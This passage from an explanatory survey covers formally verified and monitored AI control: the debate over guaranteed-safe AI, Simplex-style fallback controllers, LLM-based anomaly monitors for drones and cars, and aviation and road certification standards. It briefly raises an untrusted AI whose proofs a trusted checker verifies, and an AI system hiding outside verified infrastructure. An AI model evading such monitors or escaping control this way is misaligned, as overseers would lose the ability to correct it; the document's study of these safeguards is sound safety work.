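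Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. It doesn't have to predict a person's next step if the proof covers every step the person might take, as in the warehouse. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that passes the proof is safe with probability at least

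(1 − ε)ⁿ

As with shields, small risks per step add up over a long run, so the method favours short plans and frequent checks.

Another answer is that an AI system can only carry out an elaborate and dangerous plan if it can predict the results reliably. If so, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems less convincing on inspection, because a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the system might try, not just one good enough to make a single plan work.

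The remaining answer, and the most convincing, is that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a formal model at least lets other people check them. For example, anyone who reads the drone study can see that it assumes the obstacles never move.

### The sceptics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. His basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols rather than to the physical world. Perseverance is one of his examples. Before it landed in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its onboard software. The check ruled out certain faults in the program, but it didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis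 Dickson cites, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk.

The difficulty grows when people are involved. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and simulating them would also require measurements of their starting state. For misinformation, it isn't clear which people's minds the model would have to include.

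Dickson also argues that if it were practical to prove that a drone can never hurt anyone, somebody would probably have done so already, because such a proof would be extremely valuable with or without advanced AI. Better AI may write proofs faster, but he considers the model and the specification the harder part, and experts have already spent millions of hours on the science behind them. Even with a valid proof, a machine's owner would have to confirm that the machine matches the design in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

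Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more practical objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

### Where the two sides have moved

A reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that the approach won't suit everything. It considers chatbots a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates, since scientists understand them well and individual people's decisions matter less.

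The reply's main point is that a model can be sound without being precise, like the deliberately oversized regions that SanDRA predicts for other cars. For a virus, one would compare each viral protein with the proteins on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate the whole body, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies. This check is a much smaller problem than Dickson's, but it still needs a model of protein binding that never misses a dangerous pair, and it doesn't cover harm by other routes, such as someone inserting the DNA directly into a cell.

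The reply also relies on monitors to detect when reality departs from the model. Its example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no proven error bound. A monitor could detect when the ball's behaviour no longer matched the simulation and switch to a backup controller. The switch has to happen in time, which may be difficult for a rover because sand may look normal until the wheels are already stuck.

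Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. He prefers to have an untrusted AI supply a proof along with its design or action, and a small trusted program check the proof.

Another participant in the same discussion objected that a program can comply with its specification and still cause harm elsewhere. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover all the software the program might reach. Omohundro focuses instead on proving that important infrastructure withstands attacks. That seems more achievable, but it protects only verified systems. He agreed that an AI system hiding outside them could be a huge problem.

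Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026. Recent machine-written proofs about encryption code and other software support this prediction and weaken the argument that verification takes too much labour. They don't address Dickson's point about models and specifications, because they concern processors whose behaviour is defined in a manual.

Public funding has shifted in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of these ideas and originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a planned competition for specialised AI systems because ordinary frontier models would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The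 programme now builds general verification tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus. She also gives up another of the programme's early hopes, that of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, as she now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA attributes its change of course to rapid progress in AI, but the new focus is also the area where the sceptics have always accepted that proofs work.

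Other researchers are still pursuing the wider aim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but says that formal world models are still hard to build. RESI, a research institute led by specialists in cryptography and other fields, wants to define safety precisely and then find mechanisms that meet those definitions. It also plans to study which guarantees are impossible.

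Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully. Her programme is therefore developing tools to look for hidden assumptions and difficult cases, and monitors to compare new observations with the model. Perseverance's planners made this kind of comparison by eye when they checked Claude's route against ground-level pictures.

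## Fallback controllers and certification in cars and aircraft

A car in traffic has only seconds to respond to a planner's mistake, whereas Perseverance's human planners had hours to compare Claude's route with photographs. The car therefore needs a safe fallback ready before the mistake happens. Aircraft designers developed such fallbacks long before language models existed, and carmakers now use similar designs to guard against errors by models that drive.

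### Simple software in charge of complex software

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) presents the Simplex architecture, in which a verified controller can take over from a more capable, unverified one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose one sorting program is slow but proved correct, and another is fast but too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks the order in one pass. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct,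 even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

Simplex checks whether the verified controller could still keep the vehicle safe after a steering command. This is easier than checking whether the command is correct, which is not always possible. If the controller could keep the vehicle safe, the vehicle carries out the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the verified controller takes over. The states from which this controller can keep the vehicle safe have the same role as a shield's winning region.

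Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new at the time, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the limits in which the secondary controller could fly it.

Aircraft certification already allows software certified to a lower level to send commands to software certified to a higher one. In another of Sha's examples, the autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the software standard DO-178B. The flight guidance system, which sends the autopilot its steering commands, is too complex to meet any level stricter than C.

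Such a design works only if faults in the unverified software do not corrupt the verified parts, the verified parts run on time, and they work correctly under every fault the engineers have planned for.

### The last moment to brake

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the switching rule comes down to a short calculation. The car travels at speed v, and the obstacle is D metres away. The fallback controller needs τ seconds to take effect and then brakes at b m/s². The latest switching time is

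t = (D − v · τ − v² / (2b)) / v

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 100 metres ahead, with a delay of 0.4 seconds before it brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 8 metres during the delay and 33⅓ metres while braking. It must therefore switch to the fallback controller when the obstacle is 41⅓ metres away, so the planner can control the car for another 2.9 seconds.

A monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds has to account for how the car will move before the next check. If the planner holds the speed, the car travels 2 metres in that time, so the gap must be at least 43.3 metres now. If the planner accelerates at 3 m/s², the car will also be going faster, and the gap must be at least 44.5 metres. At 44 metres, the monitor would reject the acceleration but let the car hold its speed.

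As with SanDRA, a braking limit set for dry roads fails on ice. If the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 108 metres to stop, but the monitor would not intervene until 41 metres remained.

The car must also detect the obstacle in time. *Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), builds on an earlier design that adds a verified obstacle detector to a car's neural networks. The detector uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, and it is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

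y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives a safe top speed. Suppose k is 0.02 and c is 0.2 metres. The detector will then find a one-metre-high obstacle from 40 metres away, and a car with the brakes above can stop in that distance from 71 km/h. For an obstacle half a metre high, the distance falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to 40 km/h.

In the earlier design, the safety layer could only bring the car to a full stop. Synergistic Simplex instead reports the broken limit to the planner and requests one new proposal. If that proposal also fails the check, the safety layer takes over. Like the proof for fail-safe trajectories, the proof for this design assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that the car starts from a state with a safe way out. Under the first assumption, a second attempt adds no risk, unlike in the ten warehouse aisles,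 where the sensors were fallible.

Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use lane markings that a neural network has detected, which they say certification standards normally prohibit. They argue that this is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. But glare or dirt on the sensors they share could affect both.

### Keeping options open while a model thinks

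A stationary obstacle is easy to describe in numbers, but burning debris on a landing pad is harder because a drone can land there normally and still be destroyed. A language model may recognise such a hazard, but perhaps too late to act.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses two models to monitor a drone and respond to anomalies. The smaller model runs on the drone and turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program compares this with embeddings from earlier, uneventful flights and raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than 95% of those. The larger model then decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of its prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

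The controller has to keep these fallbacks available until the answer arrives. At every time step, it plans the normal route and a separate trajectory to each fallback area. If the larger model needs at most K steps to answer, the fallback trajectories must use identical commands for that long:

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all fallbacks i and j, and all steps k before K

After an alarm, the drone flies this shared part, so it can still reach any of the areas when the answer comes. In practice, it usually slows down.

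The car from the previous example illustrates the benefit of slowing down. Suppose something unfamiliar appears 100 metres ahead, and the car either holds its speed or brakes gently at 2 m/s² while it waits.

| Time to answer | Holding 20 m/s: gap left (needed to stop) | Braking gently: gap left (needed to stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 70 m (41 m) | 72 m (31 m) |
| 3.1 s | 38 m (41 m), too late | 48 m (21 m) |
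| 5.6 s | collision | 19 m (10 m) |
| 18.9 s | collision | must stop before the answer |

Gentle braking extends the deadline from 2.9 to 8.8 seconds. After that, the car has to brake hard whether or not the model has produced an output.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the controller can plan at least one fallback at the start and the larger model always answers within K steps, the drone always stays within its physical limits and has a feasible fallback. If the larger model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches the fallback area within the planning horizon plus one step.

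In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area the model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks ready but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that planned a fallback only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed the model 1.5 seconds to answer. When the team measured real cloud services, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, far longer than the simulation's four-second planning horizon. The physical drone used GPT-3.5, with a time limit based on measured network delays.

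Measurements of a network connection cannot show that it will never be slower than measured. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether a program could choose a fallback on its own when the language model's answer is late. The simplest solution would be a fixed default fallback, provided it is always feasible.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the models judge the scene correctly. In simulated driving scenes, the small model used on the drone detected 69% of anomalies and a larger embedding model detected 95%, both with false alarms in 5% of ordinary scenes. A version that used camera images directly had a false-alarm rate of 5% on familiar routes and 57% on new ones. In written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

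These models are old, and newer ones would probably judge better, but delay is still a concern. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about fitting driving models onto a car's own computer so that they respond in time.

### Safe driving that ruins the mission

A car can obey every driving rule and still take a route that uses up its fuel before it arrives. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the next few steps before the car carries out a command. The monitor rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. A mission consists of required checkpoints, a destination, forbidden areas and a fuel budget. Because of the budget, completing the mission counts as a safety property, like the warehouse delivery with a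 deadline.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in the simulator Highway-env with a rule-based planner. They deliberately corrupted its commands so that it skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted its budget. Each monitor faced 108 such runs:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Violations of forbidden areas | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
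| Looks ahead, driving safety only | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Looks ahead, driving safety and mission | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The monitors for driving safety could not detect any mission faults because they had no information about checkpoints or budgets. The monitor of the current state is a more informative comparison. It detected many of the faults, but often too late to save the mission, so the full monitor's advantage over it came from looking ahead. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, the full monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75% over 36 runs, but neither test involved a language model.

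Looking ahead can also make the monitor intervene unnecessarily. Without injected faults, it rejected 8% of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. This irregular pattern is probably due to chance, because the reported completion rates are consistent with only six runs per setting.

With the full monitor, 30 missions were still incomplete. The car had switched to its fallback in all 30, and 24 involved a driving safety failure, which the monitor was also supposed to prevent. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback needs to be better able to recover. It only slows down and follows the lane, and nobody has proved that this keeps the car safe starting from the states in which the fallback takes over. Sha's design uses such a proof to determine when to switch.

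### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

Some production cars now combine a learned driving model with conventional safety software. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into driving actions and can explain their reasoning in text. The first version has ten billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026).

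NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, contains two stacks. On its product page, NVIDIA describes one as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" and the other as an end-to-end AI stack on which Alpamayo runs. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the AI stack does the car's core driving, while the conventional stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails.

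The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it at all times. In October 2026, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that Mercedes-Benz planned to introduce the system in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. It was already available in China and North America by then.

Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA are also preparing an S-Class for Level 4, where the car drives without human supervision under defined conditions. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same two stacks running in parallel. Mercedes-Benz says the car also has redundant steering, braking, computers and power supply. These protect against a broken part, but a backup brake doesn't help if the planner never commands braking.

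Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects on NVIDIA's platform was running as a full commercial service in October 2026, and that most still needed regulatory approval.

NVIDIA explains in its safety report that a Level 2 system must detect failures and return control to the driver, while a more automated car has to reach a safe condition by itself. A human fallback needs more time than an automated one. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the car in the braking example has to hand over control 73 metres before the obstacle instead of 41.

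Neither company explains in these documents what triggers the switch to the conventional stack, how long it takes or how often it happens. Constellation Research reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components in a January 2026 talk. The only description of how it works comes from Stellar Moments' unofficial summary of the talk, according to which the evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when confidence is high and uses the conventional stack when it is low.

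If this is accurate, the evaluator differs from Simplex, which switches according to whether the car can still recover. A confidence rule could leave a planner in charge when it has high confidence in a wrong answer, as in the C-TRAIL example with five identical wrong answers. The guardrails might still catch the mistake, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the guardrails check and how much braking ability their design assumes.

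In S&P Global Mobility's *Q&A with NVIDIA*, NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani, mentions tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors or corrupted data, and compares them to the error correction in computer memory. These monitors help find faulty results, but a planner can also misjudge a scene when every component is working normally. Kani also says that NVIDIA's openly available models are development tools that other companies have to adapt and make safe for their own cars. Downloading Alpamayo therefore doesn't provide the protection of the CLA's conventional stack.

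### What aviation authorities accept

Aircraft software certification relies on traceability. Under DO-178C, which replaced the standard in Sha's example, developers link code to written requirements and test it against them. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs. This process suits a verified fallback but doesn't help with a language model, because nobody can trace the model's individual weights to requirements. Even Level C software needs written requirements and tests based on them, so a language model couldn't simply replace the flight guidance system in Sha's example.

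Aviation authorities are working on guidance for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers on "learning assurance", which covers how developers collect data, train a model and check the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint process standard when *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field.

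Grosvenor and colleagues find five common expectations in guidance from aviation, space and nuclear power:

- A validated reference, not the learned model, makes the final decision.
- An independent check covers every consequential action.
- The system deals explicitly with uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.
- A person can override it.
- Developers document its whole life cycle.

This closely resembles Simplex with a human supervisor. The abstract's claim that such guidance "now requires this pattern" is too strong because, by the paper's own account, the sources include concept papers, roadmaps, a proposed rule and research articles, and don't form a single certification regime. The team also works for a company that builds a system of this kind.

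The FAA has been similarly cautious in its first use of AI in its own operations. The airspace management system it introduced in September 2026 supports existing tools, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### What the road standards ask for

Several documents cover road vehicles because a car can be dangerous for different reasons. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a computer crash. It rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. It recommends formal verification of software for the two highest ratings but doesn't require it.

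ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two components. They can give the full rating to a guardrail and none to the planner, as long as the two are sufficiently independent. This is a strong incentive to build a car with two stacks. To establish independence, the engineers have to show that a fault in the planner can't disable the guardrail and that one sensor error can't cause errors in both.

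ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that come from the limits of a function rather than a malfunction. A planner may mistake a child for a traffic cone, for instance, while working as its developers built it. NVIDIA's safety report gives the example that failures to detect a pedestrian must be sufficiently rare. Most of a language model's mistakes would fall under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and the argument that they are safe enough.

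UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around the safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. For the claim that a car won't hit a stationary obstacle, the evidence might include:

- a proof of the stopping formula
- brake tests with worn tyres on wet roads, to support the assumed deceleration
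- measurements or a proof of the distance at which the detector finds an obstacle
- evidence that the switch runs on time and that the planner can't bypass it, the condition behind the separation theorem for gates

A safety case states the assumptions behind a proof and gives evidence for each. An assessor can reject it because the brake tests are inadequate, even if the proof is correct.

Regulations from the United Nations have legal force in countries that apply them. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. In its original version, Regulation 157 contains a rule much like the one for the latest switching time. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision when the time to impact is greater than

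v / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 metres per second, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². It applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for long enough. Authorities check compliance with documents and tests, and the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the car will brake in every possible case. Drafts of a broader UN regulation for automated driving combine a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring of cars in use.

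| Document | Main evidence | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Traceable requirements, reviews and tests | Can replace some tests |
| ISO 26262 | Safety case, hazard analysis and tests | Recommended for the highest ratings |
| ISO 21448 | Scenario analysis, tests and driving data | Optional |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Assurance argument for the AI component | Optional |
| UL 4600 | Safety case, updated with data from operation | Optional |
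| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | Documents, audits and driving tests | Not required |

None of these documents requires a formal proof of the whole system or accepts a good driving record alone. Driving records can support a safety case, but they take a long time to collect. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as for the million-mile car, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate.

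### What the certificates cover

The certificates NVIDIA describes cover other parts of the system, not Alpamayo's decisions. In a June 2026 article on robotaxis, NVIDIA states that the core of its operating system complies with ISO 26262 at ASIL D. A layer of this software keeps safety-critical functions separate, so that failures elsewhere can't reach the vehicle's controls. This helps meet Sha's condition that the unverified software must not corrupt the verified parts, but the operating system will still carry out bad driving decisions.

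NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also lists certified development processes and an inspection laboratory. The laboratory checks how other companies integrate NVIDIA's safety components, and its reports support a separate certification of the complete system. Stellar Moments' summary claims that every line of code in the CLA is safety-certified, which is more than these documents claim.

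A carmaker can already sell a car with a language-model planner as driver assistance, because a person remains responsible for supervising it. This doesn't show that anyone has certified the planner to drive alone. In their October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's whole life as a challenge. They want developers to update the safety specifications along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. Even when the proof for a fallback controller still holds after the model changes, the manufacturer has to check that the new model responds in time and doesn't trigger the fallback so often that the car becomes useless.
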